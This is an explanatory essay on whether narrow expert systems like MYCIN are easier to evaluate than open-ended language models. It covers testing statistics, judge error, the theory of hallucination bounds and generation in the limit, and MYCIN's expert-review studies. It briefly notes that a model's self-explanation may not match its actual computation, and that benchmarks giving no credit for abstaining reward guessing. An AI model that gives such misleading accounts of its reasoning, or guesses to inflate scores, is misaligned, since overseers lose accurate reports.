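# Expert systems and open-ended generation: does limiting a problem make a system's output easier to judge?

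## What expert systems and open-ended generators are

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge, usually recorded as if-then rules, to one kind of problem, such as choosing a drug for a bacterial infection. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt, which can be almost any request. The model's task is open-ended generation when a prompt has more good replies than anyone could list.

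The narrower program seems easier to check, because a judge can compare the name of a bacterium with a laboratory result but has no comparable standard for an essay. This doesn't show how much of the ease comes from the program and how much from the problem, or what a user loses when someone narrows the problem.

### Inside an expert system

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules about the subject. The inference engine is the general program that applies them, and it contains no medical knowledge. MYCIN also kept a record of what the physician had entered about the current case and what the program had concluded so far.

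One of its rules, which Shortliffe works through in *Details of the Consultation System*, is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that a specialist attaches to the rule. A factor of +1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means the evidence rules it out, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against balances.

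MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To recommend a drug it needed the identity of the organism, so it looked up the rules that bear on identity and took their conditions one by one. Where a condition concerned something a laboratory would report, it put a question to the physician. Suppose the physician enters "gram-negative" without qualification, which counts as 1.0. For the shape the physician types "rod" followed by an 8, on a scale of ten, and for growth in air "aerobic" followed by a 6. The program stores these as .8 and .6. All three values exceed .2, the level a condition has to pass, so the rule applies. The program takes the lowest of the three as its confidence in the conditions together and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

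.6 × .8 = .48

The case record now lists Enterobacteriaceae at .48. If another rule supports the same conclusion at .5, the program combines the old value X and the new value Y as X + Y(1 − X), which gives .48 + .5 × .52 = .74. Each additional supporting rule closes part of the remaining gap to 1.

Because MYCIN logged every rule it used, a physician could ask for its reasoning. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session on a real Stanford patient with meningitis. Question 35 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule behind the question. It had already established five of the rule's conditions, and if the sixth held, there would be evidence for *E. coli* (.75) and several other bacteria. When the user later asked why the program had covered for *E. coli*, it listed that rule, now at .74, and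 one other.

This gives a judge a lot to work with, though less than it seems to. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, acknowledges that the team's attempt to ground certainty factors in probability theory was flawed. In practice, the factors combined an organism's likelihood with the danger of leaving it untreated, and the ranking of two hypotheses with similar scores meant little. The rules also didn't distinguish a chance association at one hospital from a definition or a known cause, so a physician could see which rule produced an answer without knowing whether to trust the rule.

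### Getting the rules

Few of these rules appeared in textbooks in usable form, so programmers had to get them from specialists, a process that the Stanford group and others came to call knowledge engineering. The programmer, or "knowledge engineer", learned enough about the subject to ask sensible questions, agreed on a vocabulary with the specialist, and wrote the specialist's answers as rules.

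Entering a single rule was easy. In a 1974 example from *Knowledge Engineering*, the user types, in near-English, that if the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user enters 9, and the program prints the rule back for approval.

Most of the work came afterwards. The specialist proposed a change, and the engineer made it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. If something had, they discussed it and started again. Otherwise, the specialist tried new cases until one revealed a fault, and the cycle restarted. They stopped when a substantial number of cases ran without trouble. MYCIN originally had 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978.

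The MYCIN team thought this loop was simple and effective, but also one of the main reasons that expert systems took so long to build. Some specialists needed to see similar rules before they could decide whether new evidence merited a .5 or a .8, although the team had assumed that a specialist could write each rule without looking at the others. Some specialists also needed to understand how the program would use the rule. New kinds of medical knowledge sometimes forced changes to the code itself. The team had no tool for reaching agreement when specialists used different concepts, and its best solution was to put one person in charge of consistency. Experts also often cannot put into words the knowledge behind their own judgements, as King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, and better software could not remove that difficulty.

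### How a language model differs

A language model gets its knowledge from training rather than interviews. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Senator (2026) compares the expert-system boom with the present one in *Implications for AI Research* and describes such knowledge as extensive and easy to reach but uncurated, possibly inaccurate, and held in a form that people can hardly examine. The model has no numbered rule to print when a user types WHY. A user can still ask for its reasons, but the reply is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the first answer.

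MYCIN printed organisms and doses from its own lists. A language model can reply with a diagnosis, a letter to the patient or a poem about the infection, and each of these can take countless acceptable forms.

King argues that expert systems did not "hallucinate", or make things up, as long as their facts and rules were correct and their inference was sound. The claim depends heavily on that condition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a foetus, and the program accepted it. Nobody had written a rule that covered the case, so no rule had misfired. Explicit rules make an error easy to trace once somebody notices it, but they do not guarantee freedom from error.

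The two technologies can also be combined. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes building an expert system by prompting a language model for knowledge about a chosen domain. King wants language models to translate the scientific literature into formal statements, which logical reasoners and, where necessary, people would then check. This would speed up the slowest part of the old method. The result would still be an expert system, because its knowledge would be stored as statements that a person can read and correct.

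### Three ways to limit a problem

A bounded problem has stated limits. These can apply to the range of inputs, the set of possible answers, or the criterion of correctness, and a problem can have any of these limits without the others. People who call a problem "narrow" usually treat the three kinds of limit as one property.

A system that only ever receives the request "Write a metaphor about time" has a single possible input, but it can give endless different answers, and no rule settles which of them is good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to 25 language models, 50 times each. Most replies compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. This similarity came from the models' own tendencies, since nothing in the task required it.

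Limiting the possible answers but not the inputs doesn't guarantee that one answer is correct. For example, a judge who has to pick the better of two replies to any request can give only two verdicts, but the requests are unlimited, and so are the ways to disagree about what "better" means. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of replies to open-ended requests, and for many pairs the verdicts split widely.

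In mathematical proof, the criterion for judging an answer is almost the only thing that is limited. The statement to be proved may come from any branch of mathematics, and nobody can list its possible proofs in advance. But once someone has written the statement and the proof in a formal language, a program can check each step against the rules of logic and accept or reject the whole proof without relying on anyone's opinion.

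MYCIN, the program most often held up as a model of the bounded system, had firm limits on its inputs and answers. In 1975 it used 65 clinical parameters, most with a stated range of expected values, and when it could not recognise a physician's reply, it displayed sample replies and repeated the question. Its diagnoses came from a predefined list of 120 organisms, though if the program covers for six organisms in a case, the list still allows on the order of a billion combinations. The criterion for judging those answers, which is the limit that matters most to a judge, was much looser. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes strong disagreement among experts about the underlying medical knowledge, and MYCIN's designers assumed that the evidence in a case would support several plausible conclusions.

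All these limits belong to the task. An expert system has them because its builders wrote them into the program, but anyone can set a bounded problem for a general model too. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same 18 language models on bounded and open-ended questions, but scored the two kinds differently. "Output a random country in North America" has a finite list of right answers, so a program could check each reply against the list. "Give me a very simple way to remember the formula for tangent" has no such list, so the researchers needed one model to score quality and another to decide whether two replies meant the same thing. The second model agreed with human labels 79% of the time on its test set.

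Most of what people ask chatbots for seems to be open-ended, and so harder to judge. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to classify short English requests from real chatbot conversations, and it labeled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, about three to one. The ratio is rough because the sample leaves out long requests and extended conversations, but restricting a system to closed-ended questions would still exclude a large share of current requests.

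### From DENDRAL to language models

Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, which King calls the first expert system, at Stanford in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of molecules from instrument data. MYCIN grew out of it in the early 1970s. MYCIN did well in tests against specialists, but its developers retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978 without trying it on hospital wards. That year, the Digital Equipment Corporation and a group at Carnegie Mellon University began R1, which checked and completed orders for computers and came into daily commercial use. A boom followed, and Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone. The boom ended in the late 1980s, when buyers found the systems brittle and costly to maintain, and researchers turned towards programs that learn from data. The transformer, a neural-network design from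 2017, led to today's language models. The number of paper titles mentioning large language models at the yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

### Two claims

The case for narrow systems contains two separate claims, that they are easier to judge and that they perform better. King makes a version of the first when he counts among the strengths of expert systems that people could inspect their reasoning and check their conclusions. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik make the second in *Expert Systems* (1986), written at the height of the boom, where they say that the success of an expert system "is often due to this narrow focus".

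The quality of a system's output is separate from how easy it is to judge. A program that answers "*E. coli*" to every case is easy to score but useless to a physician. A language model could write an excellent treatment plan, and two specialists might still disagree about whether it is the right one.

Claims about ease of judging and claims about performance also need different evidence. Evidence about ease of judging includes how often two judges give the same verdict on the same output, how much work a verdict takes, and whether an automatic checker (a program that accepts or rejects output by a fixed rule) can replace the judges. To compare performance, a trial has to give both systems the same cases and score them against the same gold standard, the answer that counts as correct. A trial that gives the expert system a narrow problem and the language model a broad one cannot settle either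 claim, because any difference in the results might come from the problems.

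## Theory: why limits help testing and what they cost in breadth

Suppose a system answers 50 test cases and a perfectly reliable judge finds no errors. The system may still fail in use, because users will bring cases that the test did not contain. A tester can quantify the remaining doubt with elementary probability. The result does not depend on how narrow the system is, although narrowness helps the tester in other ways.

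### What a clean test proves

Let p be the chance that the system fails on a case drawn at random from real use. It passes one such case with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 50 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand, at the same confidence, takes about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure among the 50 raises the upper bound from 6% to about 9%.

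Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30. They addressed it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

The 95% describes the testing method. If the true failure rate were 6%, only about 4.5% of 50-case tests would show no failures. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 6%, since that also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the calculation, and warns that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a buyer who treats 6% as the expected failure rate may reject a good system merely because it has had few tests. Rules that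 a specialist has read and approved are prior knowledge of this kind, and an expert system provides more of it than a language model does.

The formula does not include the size of the domain. Three thousand tests without a failure give the same assurance about a chatbot as about a program for meningitis, if the tester draws the cases from real use and can tell a failure from a success. Both conditions are much easier to meet for the meningitis program.

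A test gives a reliable failure rate only if its cases are representative of the requests the system will meet. Suppose 90% of those requests are routine and the system handles them perfectly, but it fails on all the others. A test of 3,000 routine requests would find no failures, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%, when the real rate is 10%. A hospital can avoid this error by testing a system on the next few hundred patients with the disease in question. Nobody has a comparable sample of what people will ask a chatbot next year, and the requests change as users discover what the system can do.

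The cases also have to be independent. Fifty slight variations on one patient are closer to one test than to fifty. Cases the builders have already used to correct the system hardly count. When MYCIN's engineers reran old cases after each change and got a clean result, they learned that they had broken nothing, but they learned little about how the system would handle new patients.

A broad system often also needs a separate upper limit on the failure rate for each kind of use. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the 3/n rule to subgroups by age and sex as well as to the whole trial. If a tester runs 3,000 tests without a failure, spread evenly over 30 kinds of request, each kind gets 100 tests. The limit is then 3% for each kind, compared with 0.1% for all requests together. Someone who uses the system for only one kind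 of request should rely on the 3% limit.

Finally, a record may be clean only because nobody looked hard for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore considers how thorough the detection methods were before it applies the rule. If the judge notices only half of all failures, each test reveals a failure with probability p/2, and the upper limit on p after 50 clean tests doubles to 12%.

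### Testing every input

Limiting a program to ten yes/no inputs leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, few enough for a tester to run them all. Testing every case gives certainty that no sample could, and it doesn't matter which cases are common or whether the tests resemble real use.

Testing every possible input works only if the list of inputs is short, the program always gives the same output for the same input, and somebody knows the right output for every case. A model may answer "Output a random country in North America" differently on each run, so one good reply does not show that the next will be good. Thirty yes/no inputs produce about a billion cases, which a computer could run but no panel of specialists could judge.

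Most expert systems have far too many possible inputs to test them all. Even if each of MYCIN's 65 clinical parameters had allowed only two values, there would have been about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them at a million per second would take more than a million years. So even a program that is very narrow by everyday standards may be testable only on a sample of its possible inputs.

### Judges who make mistakes

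The calculations so far assumed a judge who is always right about the failures that he or she reports. Suppose instead that a judge gives the wrong verdict on a fraction e of outputs, calling good ones bad and bad ones good equally often. If a system's true rate of good outputs is a, the judge will approve

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

of them. For a second system with true rate b, the formula is the same with b in place of a. Subtracting one from the other removes the lone e, and the measured gap is (1 − 2e)(a − b). The true difference between the systems has shrunk by the factor 1 − 2e.

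When the judge's error rate e is 0.3, the gap between two systems is multiplied by 0.4. If one system is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the judge will approve 66% and 58% of their answers. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so the tester needs nearly ten times as many cases to detect it with the same reliability. At e = 0.5 the judge does no better than chance and the gap disappears.

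The tester usually doesn't know e, but can estimate it by having two judges look at the same outputs. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − e)² + e²

For e = 0.3 this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Two such judges agree 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from two coin flips, and both are wrong in almost a sixth of those agreements. The formula can also be used to estimate error from agreement. If A is the rate of agreement, the shrinking factor is the square root of 2A − 1, so judges who agree on 80% of outputs each err on about 11%, and a true gap is measured at about 77% of its size.

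Such judges also make the 3/n rule unusable. With e = 0.3, a flawless system would appear to fail about 15 of its 50 tests. To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs a judge whose errors are rarer than that, or a more accurate second check of every reported failure.

Adding judges helps if their errors are independent. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of three is wrong on about 22% of outputs, and the majority of 25 on fewer than 2%. But people with the same training or tastes also make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than independent judges would without being right more often. For example, a panel whose members all like long answers will unanimously prefer the longer one. Language models used as judges may also share such preferences.

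The arithmetic also applies only if every output has a true verdict. When the 25 people in the study by Jiang and colleagues split over which reply was better, some may have made mistakes, but others may have wanted different things from a reply. In that case, a larger panel measures how common each preference is, and e has no meaning. Fixing the criterion in advance removes this problem, which limiting the inputs cannot do.

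### Checking and finding

A judge can be reliable without being able to do the task. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. The search becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long, but a computer can still do the multiplication easily. Such problems are well suited to testing because a program can check each answer without anyone knowing the correct one beforehand.

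Checking an answer can take as much work as producing it when correctness depends on how the answer compares with every alternative. It is easy to confirm that a delivery route visits all thirty towns on a list. To confirm that it is the shortest such route, the checker has to show that no shorter one exists, which can be as hard as finding the shortest route. A treatment plan is hard to check for a different reason. The specialist who judges it usually has to think through the case as if writing the plan, and the patient's recovery doesn't prove the plan was good, because patients sometimes recover under poor treatment.

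Checking a result can even be harder than producing it. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, draws on work for Terminal Bench, a collection of tasks that AI agents carry out at the command line. He accepts only tasks whose results a program can check almost without error, and rejects requests like "make this game more fun". He also proposes a rough test of whether a task is well specified, in which two experts each write a checking program from the task's description. Any solution that passes one program should also pass the other.

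Even for tasks that meet this standard, Bercovich calls the checkers "the hard part". A task's author tends to build the checker around one solution, their own, so it can reject an agent's correct answer that uses a method the author never considered. He describes writing a checker as a process of discovery, in which the author watches many attempts to learn what else might count as correct. The usual fix is to tighten the instructions so that fewer kinds of answer are acceptable, because this is simpler than making the checker accept every correct answer.

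Limiting the answers a system can give makes scoring more reliable, but it can also change what the test measures. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant for a bare number, the test has measured whether the agent follows a format.

### A lower limit on errors

The relation between checking and finding also affects how often a language model must be wrong. To produce only valid text, a model must in effect be able to tell valid text from invalid. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expressed this as an inequality for base models, which have learned to match a body of text but have not yet been trained further on feedback.

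Take the set of all plausible replies and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now use the model as a classifier. It labels a reply valid if the model would produce that reply with probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid replies drawn from the training distribution and half errors drawn at random with equal chances. Then

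err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error.
- err_iiv is the fraction of the mixture that the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid replies and errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all replies above the threshold and the probability that those replies have in the training distribution.

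The proof treats replies above and below the threshold separately. Each error above it adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's error rate on the mixture, but the model produces that error with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier is wrong about the valid replies. If those replies make up a share q of the training distribution, they add q/2 to its error rate. The total probability the model puts below the threshold must be within δ of q. At most |V|/|E| of that can be on valid replies, because each has probability no higher than 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

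Birthdays show how it works. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and leave out for the moment the possibility of answering "I don't know". One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on exactly half of the mixture. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0, and

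err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

A blind guess among 365 dates is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is almost exact here. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Training text mentions many birthdays, and models seldom get Einstein's wrong. To estimate how many facts a model has missed, the same researchers count those that occur exactly once in the training data. Alan Turing devised this method to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, since many single sightings suggest many more unseen cases. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts small corrections from this bound, about two percentage points plus δ for a hundred million training examples and 364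 wrong dates.

The inequality loses its force when there is only one wrong answer, as in a true/false question. The threshold 1/|E| is then 1. No reply can have a probability above 1, so the classifier rejects everything and is wrong on half of the mixture, while |V|/|E| is also 1. The result is err ≥ 1 − 1 = 0, which is true of any system whatever. Kalai and colleagues therefore proved a separate bound for questions with C choices and one right answer:

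err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could reach with any threshold. The paper's example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. With two choices and opt at one half, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

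Limiting the possible answers can lower a system's error rate without adding any knowledge. A system that knows nothing and guesses is wrong about 99.7% of the time on people's birthdays and 50% of the time on true/false questions. Someone comparing a system that picks from a short list with one that writes freely can mistake this effect for expertise.

### How abstention escapes the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors if abstention counts as valid. It does not contradict the inequality, because it puts all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in the training text, which makes its δ very large. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful exception, a program with a database of fixed questions and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it answers everything else with "I don't know". Errors of this type are therefore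 avoidable, but the researchers show that a base model cannot avoid them while it remains calibrated.

Ordinary training pushes a base model towards calibration. If the model gives its favoured replies too much total probability, scaling that probability down improves its fit to the text, so training tends to correct the error. Later training can reintroduce the error. GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its actual success rate before reinforcement learning (training by reward), but less closely afterwards.

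Models could thus learn to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only help. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

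For some questions, abstaining is the only valid response a system can give. For example, there may be no feasible way to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, however good the model is.

Long answers are harder to fit into this scheme. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. Under the strict rule, a biography with 50 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, counts as correct only about 60% of the time, so length alone makes open-ended generation look bad.

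The database program also shows the drawback of abstaining, because it is never wrong but hardly ever useful. Checking only whether outputs are valid would not reveal this, so theorists have looked for a way to measure what a generator leaves out.

### Generating from an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats generation as a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. Both players have the same list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a string in K that the adversary has not yet shown. The generator gets no feedback on whether its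 strings are correct. It wins if, after some finite number of turns, it never makes another mistake.

An older version of the game asked the learner to name K, and in 1967 Mark Gold proved that this is impossible even for simple lists of candidates. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly when it can be done. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating is possible for every list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

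An example with numbers in place of sentences shows why the two tasks differ. The candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and the sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, where Lₙ contains the numbers from 1 to n and, beyond n, only the powers of ten. If the largest number seen so far is m, both the full set and Lₘ fit everything the learner has seen. The target may be Lₘ if the learner settles on the full set. If the learner settles on Lₘ instead, the adversary can reveal a number outside Lₘ and begin again, so no finite amount of evidence settles whether the target is the full set or one of the others.

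Generating is easy by comparison. A generator that produces only powers of ten is right whichever candidate is the target. But its output is narrow, since only seven of the first million numbers are powers of ten.

The general method of Kleinberg and Mullainathan has the same weakness. It keeps a series of candidate sets that fit the evidence, each contained in the one before, and moves to smaller and smaller ones. At some point the set it is using lies inside K, and it makes no more errors. But it can never confirm that this has happened, so it continues to move to smaller sets, and its outputs may end up covering a vanishing part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan called this a tension between validity and breadth, and asked whether it was unavoidable.

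In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) define full breadth as a generator's possible outputs eventually including everything in the unseen part of K and nothing else. They showed that if Gold's identification game cannot be won for a list of candidates, no generator can achieve this breadth for that list. Their main result uses examples drawn at random, so the failure does not depend on an adversary choosing them.

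If a generator's possible outputs matched K, a learner could identify K by comparing those outputs with the candidates, but K is assumed to be impossible to identify. The comparison requires a way to decide whether the generator could ever produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this is always possible for systems that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which include present language models. The impossibility remains even if the generator may miss a finite number of strings, at least for generators that eventually stop changing.

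Negative evidence is one of two things that help. A learner that also sees strings labelled as outside K can achieve both validity and full breadth for every numbered list of candidates. Specialists supplied this kind of evidence when they told MYCIN's engineers that a conclusion was wrong, and people do the same when they mark a chatbot's replies as false.

Limiting the candidates to a finite list also removes the conflict with breadth, because a learner can then always identify the target language K eventually. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, with a finite list, a generator can avoid all errors after a number of examples fixed in advance. No such number exists for identifying the language. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", the adversary can show only even-length strings for as long as it likes, so the learner can't tell which language is K. A generator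 can still be right from the start by producing only even-length strings, which belong to both languages.

This is the theory's clearest support for the idea that narrowness helps. But the limit shortens the list of languages that the generator has to consider possible before it sees any evidence, and each language on that list may still be infinite.

### How much a valid generator can cover

Covering all of K is a severe standard. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) instead measure what fraction of K a generator produces. They list the strings of K in a fixed order, count how many of the first N the generator ever produces, and divide by N. The lower density is, roughly, the lowest level to which this fraction keeps returning as N grows. The original method can have density zero. Kleinberg and Wei found a method whose lower density exceeds a fixed positive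 number for every numbered list of candidates.

Later in the year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised that number from 1/8 to 1/2 and showed that nothing higher is possible. This is because the adversary names a string on every turn, so even a generator that knows K can lose about half of the strings to the adversary.

The example with numbers shows how a generator can reach one half without giving up validity. Whenever the adversary reveals a new number that is not a power of ten, the generator risks an error by replying with the smallest number that neither side has used. Otherwise it replies with the smallest unused power of ten. If the target is one of the sets Lₙ, it contains only finitely many numbers that are not powers of ten, so the generator takes finitely many risks and makes finitely many errors. If the target is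 the full set, the generator keeps taking risks forever, but its replies are always valid and it produces about half of all numbers.

Sometimes the adversary never reveals part of the language. If the strings it reveals have density α in K, the best possible guarantee is α/2, so a generator that sees examples from only 40% of a language can still cover 20% of it. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives a simpler algorithm with the same guarantee.

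However, a set can be dense along a list and still have large gaps. In the example, the adversary might reveal a thousand consecutive numbers near one billion while the generator is still filling gaps among the small ones. The generator will then never produce any of that thousand. It loses nothing on average because it has gained elsewhere, but if nearby numbers stood for similar texts, it would have missed an entire topic.

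A different strategy fixes this by pairing the powers of ten with each other in order, and the remaining numbers with each other in order, so 2 goes with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. When the adversary names one member of a pair, the reply is the other. This covers about half of every long stretch of numbers.

Such a repair is not always possible. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, measure breadth by its worst value over all large stretches (lower Banach density). They construct lists of candidates for which every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. For the same candidates, a generator can still reach a density of one half along the list.

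In their follow-up paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) calculate the best possible local coverage for each target when strings lie along a line. This value can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the candidates, and a single generator attains it for every target at once.

Language models usually represent a text by many coordinates, so that similar texts lie close together in a space of many dimensions. In two dimensions or more, a single best generator need not exist. Kleinberg and Wei build a family of candidates with one special member. Some generator guarantees a local density of 1/4 when the special language is the target, and another guarantees 1/2 for each of the others. But a generator that guarantees x for the special language and y for the rest must satisfy

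x + y ≤ 1/2

A generator that reaches 1/4 on the special language can therefore reach at most 1/4 on the others, and one that reaches 1/2 on the others gets 0 on the special one. The conflict arises because the measure checks boxes of every shape. Roughly, each small square of four points yields one useful output, which can help cover either the long horizontal boxes or the tall vertical ones, and the generator has to choose before it is clear which the target will require. The designer has to decide which targets matter more.

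Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) found in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that letting a generator keep making errors does not generally let it cover more of a language. Allowing errors indefinitely at a limited rate makes generation possible for some uncountable collections of languages for which it was otherwise impossible. For other collections, no error rate raises the density, a measure of breadth, above zero. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports that errors at a vanishing rate help only when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the language.

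### From the game to working systems

None of these theorems predicts how often a particular chatbot will be wrong. "Eventually" may mean after ten examples or after more than anyone will ever collect, and a generator that wins the game may make any finite number of errors first. The generator may also use unlimited computation. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) moves closer to practice by defining hallucination and breadth with a tolerance, so a generator can fall slightly short on either.

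The figure of one half results from the rule that the generator produces one string for each string it sees. If it produced C strings per turn, the figure would be C/(C + 1), which is 90% when C is nine. One half is not an estimate of the share of good answers that a language model can give.

The impossibility results concern the worst case: for some lists of candidates, no generator can succeed. Nobody has shown that English or medicine resembles those lists. Real developers also use negative evidence, which the basic game does not allow. Nearly all of 25 language models compared time to a river, which is the kind of narrowness the theory studies. But the theory does not explain this result, because those models had no guarantee of validity to begin with, and a writer can find many other metaphors without risking an invalid one.

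The game also assumes that every string is either in K or outside it, and that the only difficulty is that the generator does not know which. Such a clear division is the hardest thing to obtain for open-ended work. It is a reasonable simplification for true and false statements, but an essay can be good in one respect and poor in another, and two competent readers may rank it differently, so there is no set K for a generator to learn or a judge to consult.

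## Blind judgement by specialists: the MYCIN evaluations

MYCIN's developers decided that they would have to rely on specialists' opinions to judge how well the program treated infections. They had considered using a ready-made standard of correctness, which seems available because a laboratory can often identify an infection's physical cause. They reported three evaluations between 1974 and 1979, designing each new one in response to problems with the one before.

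### Choosing a gold standard

MYCIN often had to recommend drugs before anyone knew which organism was responsible. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the chapter of the MYCIN team's book that describes all three studies, explains why the organism found later is a poor standard for judging the advice. Suppose the program recommends drugs against four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then isolates a fifth, so rare that the experts on the case had not expected it either. The advice was sound given what anyone could have known, so it is hard to call it wrong. The patient's outcome is no better a standard, because patients can recover or die after either good or bad treatment.

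The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct if its conclusions matched those of experts who had the same information, even if both turned out to be wrong. One drawback is that a program more accurate than the experts would be marked down wherever its conclusions differed from theirs.

Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, argues that evaluators should use expert opinion only when they can find no reliable external standard. They can often find one for a diagnosis by following patients until each meets criteria fixed in advance, and excluding those who never do. Treatment is harder to evaluate because each patient follows only one course, and nobody can observe what another would have done. Only a randomised trial could compare the outcomes, and it would need many clinicians and patients. MYCIN's main product was a treatment recommendation, so the team's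 decision to use expert opinion fits Miller's rule fairly well.

### Judges who knew they were rating a computer

By 1973 the developers had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN. They were increasingly impressed by its advice but wanted more than anecdotal evidence. Shortliffe asked five faculty members and fellows in Stanford's infectious-disease division to review 15 cases. Each judge ran the first case through the program and then read printouts of the other 14. Questions inserted in the printouts asked whether MYCIN had correctly decided if the patient needed treatment, which organisms mattered, what those organisms were and which drugs to give.

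A majority of the judges approved of MYCIN's performance in just under 75% of cases. The developers wanted at least 90% before offering the program for clinical use, but they did not know what score a human specialist would get from the same judges.

The judges complained that a typescript gave them no feel for the patient, and some objected to the time it took to study all 15. They also seemed to apply different and perhaps stricter criteria to a computer than they would have to a human consultant. Critics added that all five judges worked at Stanford, where the team had built the program. Prescribing habits and bacterial drug resistance vary by region, so the judges' approval might not carry over to other hospitals.

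The team recruited ten judges for a second bacteraemia study in the mid-1970s, five of them from centres elsewhere in the country. Each received a small fee, checklists and copies of 15 patients' charts up to the point where a physician had to choose a treatment. Some still took more than 12 months to return their booklets. The judges again knew that the advice came from a computer. One objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was ("You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge"), although a specialist advising from the same chart would have had the same handicap.

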